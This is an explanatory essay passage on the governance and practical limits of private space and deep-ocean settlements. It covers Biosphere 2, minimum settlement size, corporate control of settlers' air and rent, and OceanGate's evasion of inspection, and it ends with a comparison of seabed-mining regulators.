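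Keeping the air breathable is harder. In September 1991, eight people entered Biosphere 2, a sealed 1.27-hectare complex of greenhouses in Arizona, intending to live for two years on what grew inside. Over the next 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9 percent of the air to about 14 percent, roughly equivalent to breathing at an altitude of 4,000 metres. The crew became exhausted, and in January 1993 the managers pumped in oxygen from outside.

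Most of the oxygen missing from Biosphere 2 had gone to microbes in the soil, which the designers had enriched with compost. Well over ten tonnes had disappeared, and the crew of eight would have used only about three tonnes in that time. Microbes use oxygen to break down organic matter and give off carbon dioxide, while plants take up carbon dioxide and release oxygen. The microbes used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it.

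Each molecule of oxygen the microbes used should have produced about one molecule of carbon dioxide, enough to raise the level in the air above 6 percent, which is dangerous. But it stayed well below 1 percent. Jeffrey Severinghaus, Wallace Broecker and their colleagues showed in 1994, by testing the building's concrete, that the concrete had absorbed the carbon dioxide and turned it into calcium carbonate. This protected the crew from poisoning but trapped oxygen that the plants could otherwise have released.

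The designers of Biosphere 2 spent years and well over $100 million on it but did not foresee a reaction between the soil and the walls. A Martian habitat would have many such interactions and no outside air to draw on. Engineers would probably rely on machines as well as plants for oxygen. NASA's Perseverance rover has already made oxygen from Martian air, but its total output of 122 grams would last one person about three and a half hours.

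Food would keep a settlement dependent on Earth for longer. The space station recycles most of its water and some of its oxygen but imports its food. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) uses a NASA figure of 10.5 kilograms of food per person per week. At that rate, each person would need about 1.2 tonnes for the 26 months between launch opportunities. A town of 1,000 people would need 12 Starships of food at each opportunity, and a city of a million would need 12,000.

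### From 22 people to a million

Estimates of the smallest workable settlement vary so widely because they are minimums for different things.

| Estimate | What that many people could do | What they would start with or receive |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Keep a mining base staffed for 28 years | A finished base, food shipments and some new arrivals |
| 98 | Avoid inbreeding on a voyage lasting generations | A working starship |
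| 110 | Survive with simple technology | A finished base, then nothing |
| 1 million | Make everything a modern city needs | Nothing after the city is complete |

The figure of 22 comes from Arguello and colleagues, who simulated settlers with four personality types coping with accidents and late deliveries. They counted a base as stable if it kept at least ten people, or recovered to ten within about a year and a half. Groups starting with 22, 30 and 34 people succeeded, but groups of 26 and 38 failed. Extra people should not make a base less stable, and the results came from only five runs, so chance probably played a large part. The simulated base depends on shipments from Earth, so 22 is an estimate for an outpost rather than a self-sufficient settlement.

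A settlement would need enough people to avoid inbreeding. In a small group, harmful gene variants can become common by chance, and one accident can wipe out much of the group's genetic variety. *World ships* (2020), a study of multigenerational starships, quotes the researchers who proposed a figure of 98 people as calling it "a lower limit". It also describes simulations that start with 14,000 people. *Mars Colonization* (2018) cites an estimate of at least 5,000 for a settlement's long-term survival. Frozen sperm and embryos could lower all these numbers, though a settlement would still need enough adults to raise the children.

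Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked whether a group cut off from Earth would have enough hours to do all its work. In his model, a settlement of n people survives if

sum of r / n^a over all activities < working hours per person in a Martian year

Here r is how long an activity would take someone living alone, and a measures how much time people save by sharing it. For example, running an air system takes one person 380 hours a year. If a is 0.7, a hundred people sharing one system need only about 15 hours each. A person alone on Mars would need about 58,700 hours for all the activities, but a Martian year has fewer than 16,500. Salotti calculated that 110 people would have enough time for all of them.

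That number is uncertain. Salotti allows ten hours a day for sleep, meals and washing, which leaves 14 for work, but he calculates working time from the ten. His tables give a minimum of about 250 people with his printed total of working hours, and about 93 with the error corrected. His estimates for individual industries are also very uncertain, some by as much as two thirds in either direction.

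His assumptions matter more than this arithmetic. He assumes the settlers would move into a finished base, share one dome and do without computers or robots. They might accept windows that shorten their life expectancy by three to five years. A modern society would follow only "after centuries of development". The settlers would still have to make their own solar cells and spacesuits. At 110 people, the model leaves enough time for about three full-time workers on all clothing, including spacesuits, and three more on solar cells, which no factory on Earth makes from raw sand with so few people.

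A settlement that survived in Salotti's sense would be enough to keep humanity going after a disaster on Earth. Musk's city would also have to make computer chips, medicines and every spare part for its machines. Nobody has a good model of how many people that takes, so Musk's figure of a million is closer to a guess than a calculation. Iceland has nearly 400,000 people and breathable air, yet it imports its cars and computers. It does so partly because importing is cheaper, so its example doesn't prove that a million people would be too few.

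Robots could change these estimates. Salotti and Arguello's group both assume that someone has already built the base, and Musk wanted robots to do that work. Lunan (2026) described Musk's plan to send humanoid robots first, in the launch window at the end of 2026, but none had left by early December. No robot has yet built a habitat on another world. Salotti estimates that vehicles, computers and robots last around ten years, so a settlement that relied on robots would have to import replacements or build a robot industry. If robots could one day mine, manufacture and repair one another without help, the number of human residents would matter much less.

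### The case for waiting

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and her husband Zach, a cartoonist, made the best-known case for delay in their book *A City on Mars* (2023). Foust noted in his review of the book that they dedicated it to the "space settlement community" and said they still shared its hopes. But according to Publishers Weekly's review, they concluded that "there is no urgent need to settle space" and that solving the practical and legal problems would probably take centuries. They favored doing the research first, especially on reproduction and closed habitats, and then sending a large number of people at once. They also feared that a race for territory could start a war on Earth.

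Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who helped found the Mars Society, replied in Quillette's *Why We Should Settle Mars* (2023). He accused the Weinersmiths of listing dangers while playing down the ways to overcome them. By their method, he joked, one could prove Earth uninhabitable because it has solar flares, germs, winters and large animals that eat people. He also saw a contradiction in calling space worthless while warning that countries would fight over it. Dale Skran of the National Space Society went further and published a 90-page critique, announced alongside Skran (2024), in *No City on Mars?*

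Zubrin is right that a list of hazards does not show that settlement is impossible. Soil can block radiation, and water can remove perchlorate. His argument is weaker for pregnancy, because people have only ever had children in Earth's gravity. Ingenuity may also solve any problems that lower gravity causes in pregnancy, but researchers first have to identify them.

It is not contradictory to expect countries to fight over territory of little value. India and Pakistan have fought since 1984 over the Siachen Glacier, which has no permanent inhabitants and little economic value. Countries might quarrel over a lunar crater for the same reasons of prestige and fear. Zubrin answered that the Outer Space Treaty already forbids territorial claims and leaves settlers free to found new nations. He overlooked the treaty's provisions that states keep jurisdiction over their spacecraft and must supervise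 their companies.

Zubrin argues that settlers would have to invent things. A shortage of workers would push them to improve robots, a shortage of farmland would push them to improve crops, and Earth would benefit from both. He may be right that Earth would benefit, but governments could fund the same research on Earth, where engineers would not also have to keep the air breathable. Zubrin's record on timing also supports the Weinersmiths' case. According to Undark (2023), the Mars Society declared in 1998 that the first crews could reach Mars within a decade, "given the will".

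Waiting also has a weakness, because nobody can study years of human life in Martian gravity without sending people to Mars. A reasonable compromise would be to start with outposts of adult volunteers who could return to Earth, run animal breeding experiments alongside them, and postpone human births until the results were in. That would delay a permanent settlement by decades, though the engineering may take that long anyway.

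### Decades of dependence

Even on optimistic assumptions about health, the first generations of settlers would rely on Earth for food, medicines and replacement machines. Whoever ran the air, water and transport would have power over everyone in the settlement, regardless of its constitution.

Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, showed on a small scale how a fight over control of a settlement could affect its residents. In April 1994, a month into a second crew's stay, Ed Bass, the Texas billionaire who had paid for the project, removed its managers, and federal marshals helped his representatives take over the site. A few days later, two members of the first crew opened the doors from outside, arguing that the people inside were no longer safe under the new management. The seven residents had chosen neither the takeover nor the break-in, but unlike settlers in space, they could walk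 out into breathable air.

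## How a company would govern its settlers

Musk has said more about how settlers on Mars would vote than about who would own their air supply. At a conference in 2016, he predicted a direct democracy, in which settlers would vote on laws themselves, because he thought elected representatives were easier to corrupt. He suggested that a law should need 60 percent of the vote to pass, but that just over 40 percent should be enough to repeal it.

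Those rules would favour whoever owned the settlement. In a settlement of 1,000 voters, a cap on rents would need 600 votes to pass, and 401 voters could repeal it a month later. Without a cap, the company would set the rent in the leases it writes. Utrata cites three scholars who note that Musk recommends direct democracy for Mars but has given his factory workers on Earth no vote at work.

Bezos has been vaguer about government in his habitats. He follows the designs of O'Neill, whose 1977 book includes some fiction in which a profit-making consortium has jurisdiction over the habitats under UN treaties. One settler says the consortium keeps them on a "fairly loose rein" as long as profits stay high.

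In January 2020 Musk wrote that anyone who wanted to go to Mars should be able to, that loans would be available for people who lacked the money, and that there would be plenty of jobs there. Critics compared this to indentured servitude, the system in which many migrants to colonial America worked four to seven years to pay for their passage. A settler who borrowed $200,000, Musk's target fare, at 5 percent over ten years would owe about $2,100 a month. She could look for a better-paid job to cover it on Earth, but on Mars the same company might be her lender, employer and landlord.

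The comparison is unfair in one respect, because colonial courts could return runaway servants to their masters and add years to their terms, whereas American law now forbids forcing anyone to work off a debt. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude in any place under American jurisdiction, which arguably includes an American habitat on Mars. A settler there could quit her job, but she would still depend on the habitat for air.

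### Mars as a "free planet"

In 2020, SpaceX added a clause about the governance of Mars to its Starlink customer contracts. Customers who use Starlink on Mars, or on the way there, "recognize Mars as a free planet" and agree that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". They must settle disputes through "self-governing principles, established in good faith, at the time of Martian settlement".

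The Mars clause has hardly changed through several rewrites of the terms around it. The 2020 version applied California law to service on the Earth and the Moon, while Starlink's American terms from 2025 applied Texas law. The Mars clause was still in Starlink's terms for aircraft in March 2026.

No government has sovereignty over Mars, but SpaceX's customer contract is wrong to say that none has authority there. Under Articles VI and VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States must supervise SpaceX on Mars and keeps jurisdiction over the ships and habitats it registers. Congress has also extended parts of American criminal law to offences by or against Americans in places outside every nation's jurisdiction, so a murder on Mars could lead to a trial in the United States. A contract between a company and its customer cannot remove a government's legal powers.

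The space lawyer Antonino Salmeri (2020), in *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says*, concluded that the clause is void, and Phaup, writing for a law journal at the University of Richmond, agreed. Salmeri's further claim that the clause clearly violates Article VIII goes slightly too far, because the treaty binds states and SpaceX cannot violate it by putting a clause in a contract. The United States would violate the treaty if it treated the clause as valid and stopped supervising SpaceX.

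The clause might be harmless when applied to unpaid internet bills, since companies and customers often agree to stay out of court. But nobody has written the "self-governing principles" yet, and the next section of the 2025 contract sends all disputes to a single arbitrator under American rules, so a customer on Mars would have two incompatible sets of instructions for resolving a dispute.

Salmeri allowed that the clause might be one of Musk's jokes. He was more troubled by the two sides agreeing on principles in good faith when one controlled the other's survival and return to Earth. He also pointed out that SpaceX needs government licences to launch and government contracts to prosper. In the near term, this dependence would probably restrain the company more than the treaty would.

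### Air and obedience

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist, has been writing about this imbalance since 2008. He argues that because settlers must manufacture their oxygen, whoever runs the machines can threaten everyone. The inspections that a sealed habitat needs also give officials a reason to watch people closely. Rulers can then treat their critics as a danger to the settlement. Sometimes they will be right, since a strike at an oxygen plant, unlike one at a car factory, endangers people. Cockell does not think tyranny is inevitable, but he wants settlers to guard against it in their designs, for example by spreading oxygen production among many plants.

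In *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*, the political scientist Julian Waller expects authoritarian rule to be the norm in space settlements of tens or hundreds of people between about the 2040s and the 2090s. He counts any political order as authoritarian if its top leaders do not owe their positions to competitive elections.

Waller reasons that the first settlers would arrive as a crew with a commander, and that organizations tend to keep the structure they start with. If a company paid for the mission, its own structure would reinforce that hierarchy, because directors and executives do not answer to a firm's workers or tenants. Waller then applies the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that unhappy members of a group can leave, complain or stay loyal. Settlers could not leave. Complaining would be risky where everyone depends on cooperation and conditions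 outside are, in a phrase of Cockell's that Waller quotes, "instantaneously lethal", so most people would keep quiet. Waller expects much the same in settlements run by governments, since nobody elects the commander of a military base.

Waller describes three forms a company's rule could take. A militarized settlement would keep the crew's chain of command and rank nearly everyone by job, which would become awkward once there were children and retired people. An oligarchy would put a small council of senior officers in charge, as trading companies did overseas. Waller finds this the most plausible form because a corporate sponsor would probably set it up that way. Under what he calls vocational corporatism, each trade would manage its own affairs and send representatives to a central chamber. Settlers used to elections might insist on at least that much representation, and they would have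 bargaining power because skilled people would be scarce.

Waller's prediction is easier to fulfil because his definition covers a mild, popular council as well as a dictatorship. He also calls electoral democracy "simply unsuitable" for space, but his argument does not show this. People have to obey orders in a fire, but that does not mean whoever gives the orders should also set the rents and choose the judges.

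Early eighteenth-century ships offer two models for governing a settlement in a dangerous place. Pirate crews elected their captains and could depose them, but gave them absolute command in battle. Merchant captains had near-dictatorial powers all the time. The economist Peter Leeson attributes the difference to ownership. Pirates owned their stolen ships jointly, while a merchant ship's owners stayed ashore and wanted a captain who would protect their property from the crew. If he is right, an absent owner may do more than the vacuum of space to make a settlement authoritarian. The comparison somewhat overstates the prospects for democracy, though, because pirates could leave at the next port and settlers may not be able to.

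### Company-states and territory

Absent owners have governed large populations before. Utrata compares SpaceX and Blue Origin with company-states, chartered companies such as the British East India Company that also ruled people and territory. Some of these companies changed completely. The Massachusetts Bay Company, for example, turned itself into a commonwealth in 1630, as she recounts in an essay for PERC, a political economy research centre in London. The word "freemen", which had meant the company's stockholders, came to mean the citizens of a state. A company settlement could therefore become more representative over time, although Massachusetts soon limited the vote to male church members.

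Utrata accuses founders of turning space into territory in order to rule it. She means a change in how people think about space, which can happen before anyone lands. People can treat the Moon as a source of light that nobody owns, a store of minerals that miners can carry off, or a surface divided into plots. They must see it as plots before anyone can claim to govern part of it as a state governs land. In the sixteenth century, Humphrey Gilbert granted huge areas of America that he had never seen, and some of those grants had legal force after his death. King Leopold II of Belgium used treaties with African leaders, many of whom he had misled about the contents, to persuade other states to recognise his private rule over the Congo.

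Anyone can claim a piece of the Moon. Dennis Hope, a Californian, has done so for years, and no state has taken notice. Utrata expects governments to respond differently to SpaceX because it may be able to occupy the land and because its success matters to the United States.

The comparison holds best for the relationship between company and state. Governments chartered trading companies to do what they could not easily do themselves, then found the companies hard to control from a distance. The United States now depends on SpaceX for most of its launches and would depend on it even more to reach a town on Mars.

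The comparison is weaker in other respects. No indigenous people live on Mars, so settlers would not be taking it from anyone. Utrata answers that the idea of empty land is a product of colonial thinking, and that launch sites already displace communities on Earth. Both points deserve attention, but neither makes settling Mars comparable to the conquest of Bengal. As she acknowledges, modern states are also stronger, and SpaceX has no army.

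The East India Company also had a source of revenue that a company on Mars would lack. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, where millions of people already lived and worked. A company on Mars would find nobody to tax and would have to bring in every resident at great expense. If it owned the sealed building they lived in and the air inside, it could govern them without claiming any territory. The company town is therefore a better guide than the company-state to the first few decades of settlement.

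### Pullman, Illinois

George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers south of Chicago in the early 1880s. It had brick houses, indoor plumbing, a library and a theatre, and by 1893 about 12,000 people lived there. The company owned all of it, including the church, and could end a lease on ten days' notice. The economist Richard Ely visited and admired the buildings, but in 1885 he called the arrangement "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism".

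During the depression that began in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents, and it still paid shareholders their usual 8 percent dividend. According to the federal commission that later investigated, rents were already 20 to 25 percent higher than for similar homes nearby. A man who earned $40 a month and paid $14 in rent would have had $26 left before the cut and $16 after it, a fall of 38 percent. The company maintained that it set wages as an employer and rents as a landlord, and that the two were unrelated.

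Pullman workers went on strike in May 1894, and railway workers across much of the country refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. The government sent in troops, and the strike failed. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the houses because its charter did not allow it to own a town.

Pullman's tenants had advantages that settlers on Mars would lack. Cheaper homes were within walking distance, though many workers believed the company gave its tenants first claim on jobs. Railway workers elsewhere could put pressure on the company, and a state court could break up the estate, but the court's decision came four years after the strike.

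### Why a landlord might govern well

Salter, the economist who defends private ownership of land in space, thinks that ownership can make rulers behave better. In *How do we settle the final frontier?*, Salter (2026) revives a case he first made in a law journal in 2019, proposing that settlements be proprietary communities, which are privately owned and joined by contract. Apartment complexes and shopping centres are examples. An article from FEE, a free-market educational foundation, describes a hotel as such a community, with the lobby as its town square and the hallways as its streets.

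Salter argues that any government has to be strong enough to enforce rules without using that strength to rob people. It also has to find out which rules suit its residents and enforce them without wasting resources. He thinks an owner would do all this out of self-interest, because the benefits of good government are tied to a place. People will pay more to live where the streets are safe and the judges are fair, and the owner collects the difference as rent.

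For example, say a settlement has 1,000 homes and an independent dispute service would cost $1 million a year. If tenants valued it enough to pay another $150 a month per home, the owner would collect an extra $1.8 million a year and keep $800,000 of it. An owner who left disputes unresolved would lose tenants, and the property would lose value. Salter believes ordinary governments have no comparable feedback. He overlooks elections, but he is right that an official who improves a city rarely keeps any of the gain.

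He takes his model from Spencer MacCallum, an anthropologist who spent his career studying voluntary communities. MacCallum first worked on such a lease for a floating country that the businessman Werner Stiefel wanted to found, and he published a version for an imaginary orbital community, ORBIS, in 1996. In it, a company called Orbital owns the habitat and leases sites to members in perpetuity. Its promises to them serve as a constitution. Orbital may not tax members or their property, or let anyone else tax them within the habitat. It must give them information about health, safety, insurance and arbitration, and it must reimburse uninsured losses from fire, theft or injury in the public areas. MacCallum wanted administrators to have little or no police function.

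Arbitration is central to this design because there is no public court. Salter expects owners to publish a rulebook and provide a fair process, since disputes between residents lower the property's value. This reasoning is convincing for a noise dispute between two tenants, but much less so for a dispute between a tenant and the landlord, who then has a stake in who chooses the arbitrator.

Salter also argues that private settlements fit the Outer Space Treaty better than public ones, because a private community does not extend any state's sovereignty. He writes of Article VI that "supervision is not jurisdiction", but Article VIII does grant jurisdiction. Residents of an American ORBIS could therefore still turn to American law, which would make the design safer for them.

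The incentive also depends on who the owner is. Salter's landlord personally bears the losses from bad decisions. Musk controls SpaceX but owns less than half its shares, so if one of his decisions cost the company $1 billion, he would bear less than half the loss. His Mars award also depends on the number of settlers, regardless of how content they are.

Concern for reputation could still restrain whoever runs the company. A company that wanted to grow from 1,000 settlers to 10,000 would have to persuade 9,000 people on Earth to come, and they would listen to the existing settlers. This is probably the best protection early settlers would have without outside help. But it would weaken if the company ran the only communications link to Earth, or once it no longer needed recruits.

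### A rent increase on Mars

A machinist rents a room on Mars for $3,000 a month, including air, water and power. A week after a ship leaves for Earth, her landlord raises the rent to $5,000. She objects, but the next return flight leaves in about 26 months, on a ship the landlord also owns. By then she will have paid an extra $52,000.

Salter's answer to a bad landlord is to move to a better community, but he concedes that this matters less while there are few to choose from, and the machinist has no other community to move to. Once she arrived, the company no longer had to compete for her with every other place she could live, as it had before she left Earth. Economists call this a hold-up, in which one side makes an investment that is valuable in only one place and the other side then changes the terms. Oliver Williamson, whose work FEE cites in favour of private governance, is well known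 for analysing this danger.

A rough formula shows how much the landlord can overcharge before she would rather leave:

largest monthly overcharge = cost of leaving ÷ months she would otherwise stay

The table assumes that she would be equally happy on Earth, that a return ticket costs $200,000, and that she would lose $30,000 in wages during the six-month flight. All the figures are illustrative.

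| Her situation | Cost of leaving | Months she would otherwise stay | Largest monthly overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat on Earth | $3,000 | 12 | $250 |
| Mars, buying her own ticket | $230,000 | 26 | about $8,850 |
| Mars, return already paid | $30,000 | 26 | about $1,150 |
| Mars, with a rival landlord next door | $3,000 | 12 | $250 |

If a settler has to buy her own ticket home, the landlord can impose the $2,000 increase and much more, and can also raise the fare. If her return is already paid for, she would do better to leave than to pay for another 26 months, so the landlord has a reason to back down. The rows for ticket holders apply only when a ship is about to leave. Between flights, the landlord can charge as much as the settler can pay.

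She does have some power as a worker. The company could not replace a skilled machinist until the next ship arrived, and if all the machinists refused to pay, it might have to negotiate. A retired couple or an injured miner could not threaten to withhold their labour.

MacCallum's lease would protect her from eviction because it runs in perpetuity. It would protect her from the rent increase only if it also fixed the rent or a formula for changing it. The ban on taxes would not help, since a landlord whose tenants cannot leave can collect the same money as rent.

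Musk wrote in 2019 that the return ticket from Mars would be free because SpaceX needs its ships back. A free return would help settlers a great deal if they had an enforceable right to it. To give them that right, the company would have to put it in the contract, reserve enough seats, and leave the money for the trips with an outside trustee in case it went bankrupt or withdrew the offer.

Independent life support would help settlers during the months between flights. If residents owned the oxygen plant together, or several firms ran separate ones, the machinist could withhold the disputed rent without fearing for her air. The landlord could still take her to arbitration, as landlords on Earth usually have to do. But the plant would need spare parts, and if they came on the landlord's ship, the landlord would regain much of its power.

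Outside courts could help her before a ship or a rival landlord arrived. A judge in Texas could hear her case by radio, freeze the rent during the case, and fine the company's business on Earth if it disobeyed. American courts have also limited what owners of company towns may do. In 1946 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company that owned a town in Alabama could not have a Jehovah's Witness punished for handing out religious literature on its pavement.

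A contract could take much of this protection away. Under Starlink's American terms, customers give up the right to go to court, have a jury trial or bring claims as a group. The company can change the terms by giving notice and end the service whenever it chooses, and its liability is limited to six months of payments. Such terms are common for home internet, where an unhappy customer can switch to another provider. Under a Mars lease modelled on them, the machinist would have to take her claim to an arbitrator alone, under terms her landlord could change. The United States could prevent this by making access to its courts a condition of the settlement's licence. It could enforce that condition as long as the company had property on Earth to lose, and nearly all of SpaceX's customers are on Earth.

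## Private activity in the deep ocean, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has built a settlement in the deep ocean. A company that ran one would control its residents' air as completely as a company running a settlement on Mars, even if the nearest port were only a day away. Since 2023, private money has gone into floating data centres, small habitats in shallow water, tourist dives to the *Titanic* and a plan to mine the seabed. The dives and the mining plan show how much a company can do by choosing which authority it answers to.

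### Living under pressure

Every 10 metres of seawater adds about as much pressure as the whole atmosphere does at the surface. At a depth of d metres, the pressure in atmospheres is therefore roughly

pressure = 1 + d/10

People living in a habitat kept at the pressure of the surrounding water slowly absorb the compressed gas they breathe. After about a day, their tissues can hold no more. According to the diving organisation PADI, staying longer after that does not add to the decompression they will need at the end.

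People living this way must decompress slowly before they return to the surface. Commercial divers allow about one day for every 30 metres, plus one more, so someone living at 200 metres would need over a week to come up. A resident with appendicitis could not go straight to hospital, because surfacing at once would probably be fatal. There is also a limit to how much pressure people can bear. The record is still held by a diver who spent a few hours in a French test chamber in 1992 at the equivalent of 701 metres, less than a fifth of the ocean's average depth.

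For the rigid hull that deeper habitats need, a sphere is the best shape because it spreads the load evenly. Its walls need a thickness of about

thickness = pressure × radius / (2 × the stress the metal can safely carry)

and a cylinder of the same radius needs walls twice as thick. Take a steel sphere three metres in radius, with about as much room inside as a small flat. At 3,800 metres, the depth of the *Titanic*, the pressure is about 38 megapascals. If the steel can safely carry 400, the walls must be 14 centimetres thick and the sphere weighs about 125 tonnes, before anyone adds a door or a window. A bigger sphere doesn't help, because doubling the radius multiplies both the weight and the living space by eight. Each additional resident would need as much steel as the first.

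### Two habitats in shallow water

Rüdiger Koch, who built the cabin that the Thai navy dismantled in 2019, holds the men's record for the longest time living in a fixed underwater habitat. From 26 September 2024, he spent 120 days in a capsule 11 metres down off Puerto Lindo, on Panama's Caribbean coast (Guinness World Records, *Longest time spent living in an underwater fixed habitat (male)*). He told AFP he wanted to show that the sea is "a viable environment for human expansion" (Geo News, *German man sets world record living for 120 days underwater*).

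Koch spent the 120 days in a capsule with 30 square metres of floor, which hung below one of the SeaPods made by Ocean Builders, the company he co-founded. A staircase inside a tube connected the capsule to a room above the waves, and visitors used it to bring him food. The air in the capsule was presumably at normal pressure, since RNZ's *Man spends 120 days underwater setting new world record* (2025) describes the record as one "without depressurization". The stay showed that a determined person can live in a small underwater room for four months without a shower, but it did not test a hull at great depth or a human body at high pressure.

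DEEP, a British company, has built Vanguard, an underwater habitat whose crews will live at the pressure of the surrounding water. It stands on sand 17 metres down at Tennessee Reef, in a marine sanctuary in the Florida Keys. The living space is 10.7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide and holds four people for missions of five days or more, according to DEEP's *Vanguard installed at Tennessee Reef*. A buoy overhead supplies air and power, and crews swim in through an opening in the floor. DEEP obtained its last permits in March 2026 and installed the habitat later that year. DNV, a classification society (a private body that checks how ships are designed and built), must approve the habitat before anyone can live in it, Popular Science's *Underwater research lab installed in the Florida Keys* reported. DEEP does not appear to have announced a crewed stay by early December.

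Florida is paying $935,000 for up to six university teams to spend five days each in Vanguard between November 2026 and June 2027, according to Guice Offshore, a marine services company. If six teams each filled all four places, the cost would be about $7,800 per person per day. DEEP's main private backer has stayed out of public view, and nothing published shows that a technology billionaire backs either DEEP or Koch's capsule.

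DEEP's Vanguard is a research outpost, as is Sentinel, a larger habitat that the company wants to place as deep as 200 metres. DEEP has accepted outside inspection before putting anyone inside, which OceanGate refused to do.

### How the *Titan* escaped inspection

OceanGate was an American company that sold dives to the *Titanic* in a submersible called the *Titan*. On 18 June 2023 its hull imploded at about 3,350 metres, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting. Rush was not a billionaire, and by then he was lending the company his own money to keep it running. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable and described how OceanGate had removed itself from one form of oversight after another.

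OceanGate began with a conventional submersible, the *Antipodes*, which a classification society had approved. However, the Coast Guard certifies passenger submersibles only down to 150 feet (46 metres), roughly the limit for rescue divers, and OceanGate wanted to sell deeper dives. Research vessels have no depth limit and get hardly any inspection, but they may carry only crew and scientific personnel. OceanGate therefore called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", a term from spaceflight, and routed some of their payments through a non-profit foundation. Some customers paid $45,000 for a dive near New York in 2020 and could choose whether to help. Under American law they were passengers because they had paid for the ride.

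Coast Guard offices interpreted the research rule differently, and OceanGate took advantage of this. When the Miami office would allow only oceanography students aboard, the company went back to the San Francisco office, which had approved the *Antipodes* before.

OceanGate never registered the *Titan* in any country or had it classed. The Bahamas told OceanGate in 2019 that it would require classification, and the company did not reply, although its lawyer later claimed in a letter to a federal court that the *Titan* was Bahamian. An employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the *Titanic* dives would be illegal. According to the employee's testimony, Rush answered that he would operate in international waters, and that if the Coast Guard ever confronted him he would buy a congressman.

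Canadian regulators also overlooked the *Titan*, though a Canadian ship towed it from a Canadian port. The submersible arrived by road, on a ship's deck or under tow, so the system for inspecting foreign ships did not detect it. Officials confirmed that the support ship had its certificates and concluded that the submersible was covered as well, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026.

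American law applied to the *Titan* throughout, even on the high seas. Federal law treats an American company's vessel as American even if it is unregistered. OceanGate also made 26 dives with the *Titan*'s two successive hulls in the waters of Washington State, where the Coast Guard could have stopped the submersible at the dock. The main failure was in enforcement, but international rules also left a gap. The International Maritime Organization's guidelines for passenger submersibles are voluntary, and its binding safety rules for passenger ships apply only to those carrying more than 12 passengers.

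### One man in charge

OceanGate's manual gave a mission director the power to cancel an unsafe dive. The mission director reported to Rush, who also acted as safety officer and usually as pilot. During a July 2021 dive near the *Titanic*, the motors that should have dropped the *Titan*'s weights failed. The mission director repeatedly ordered the crew to jettison the whole weight tray and come up. Rush overruled the order because losing the tray, which had no spare, would disrupt later trips. He proposed that the crew wait on the bottom for up to 24 hours until metal links corroded and released the emergency weights. The crew eventually shook enough weight loose to surface.

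A year later, people aboard heard a loud bang as the *Titan* came up from another dive. Its sensor data showed that the hull behaved differently afterwards, but nobody analysed the data properly, and OceanGate kept diving. OceanGate had fired its director of operations in 2018, soon after he inspected the first hull and objected to what he found. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which did not investigate in time.

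Settlers would face the same problem for years instead of hours. A safety officer the owner can fire offers little protection when a repair is expensive, and an outside inspector can check a habitat only if they know it exists.

Residents also could not count on rescue. The *Titan* carried about 96 hours of life support, and the first robot able to reach the wreck arrived after 98 hours. The people aboard had died instantly, but the U.S. Coast Guard concluded that it probably could not have saved them even if the submersible had only been stuck. The last successful deep rescue, in 1973, was at 480 metres and took 76 hours.

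The board recommended that the Coast Guard stop treating submersibles as research vessels. It also wanted every American submersible that carries anyone besides its owner to meet a classification society's standards, operators to file dive and rescue plans in advance, and the voluntary international guidelines to become compulsory. Operators complained that the 150-foot limit stifled legitimate business and might push companies to break the rules, and the board agreed that the Coast Guard should review the limit. That seems right, since submersibles that followed the established standards had a strong safety record at great depths.

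Little of this has become law. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) says the head of the Coast Guard must decide which recommendations to adopt, and the document library on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page still listed no decision in July 2026. The workplace safety agency now forwards mariners' complaints to a Coast Guard mailbox monitored around the clock. Wallace's *USCG Update and Report* (2026) told members of an amateur submariners' club that the Coast Guard had asked early that year for details of the club's planned dives. The Coast Guard wanted the details only to prepare for rescues and did not require the club to get approval. Canada published requirements for passenger submersibles in April 2026, but in a bulletin it cannot enforce. The Transportation Safety Board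 of Canada wants binding rules for any crewed submersible that works with a Canadian support ship, which would have covered the *Titan*.

### A mining company changes regulators

OceanGate avoided every regulator it could, while The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to mine the Pacific seabed, has openly switched from one regulator to another.

The Metals Company wants to mine nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese that lie loose on the seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. This seabed is part of the Area, where the International Seabed Authority controls mining. The company's subsidiaries explored there for years under contracts with the authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. But by 2025, three decades after it began work, the authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining. Leigh Ratiner had warned Congress in 1979, correctly on this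 point, that companies would spend money for years and then have to wait for an international body.

The United States never joined the convention and has its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it, and within days The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the scheme, normally issues a licence to explore first and a permit to mine later. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* describes a rule of 21 January 2026 that was meant to streamline this process. Companies can now apply for both at once.

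The Metals Company did so and enlarged its claim from 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, about twice the size of Belgium. It estimates that the area holds 619 million tonnes of wet nodules, an average of nearly 10 kilograms per square metre. NOAA found the application fully compliant, which means only that the paperwork is complete (Ocean Mining Intel, *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA*), and scheduled a public hearing for 13 October. The company expects a decision by the end of March 2027 (BriefGlance, *NOAA Compliance Boosts TMC's Deep-Sea Mining Permit Timeline*). NOAA does not appear to have issued a permit by early December.

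| | Contract with the Seabed Authority | American permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | A company that a member state sponsors | An American company, including a foreign firm's subsidiary |
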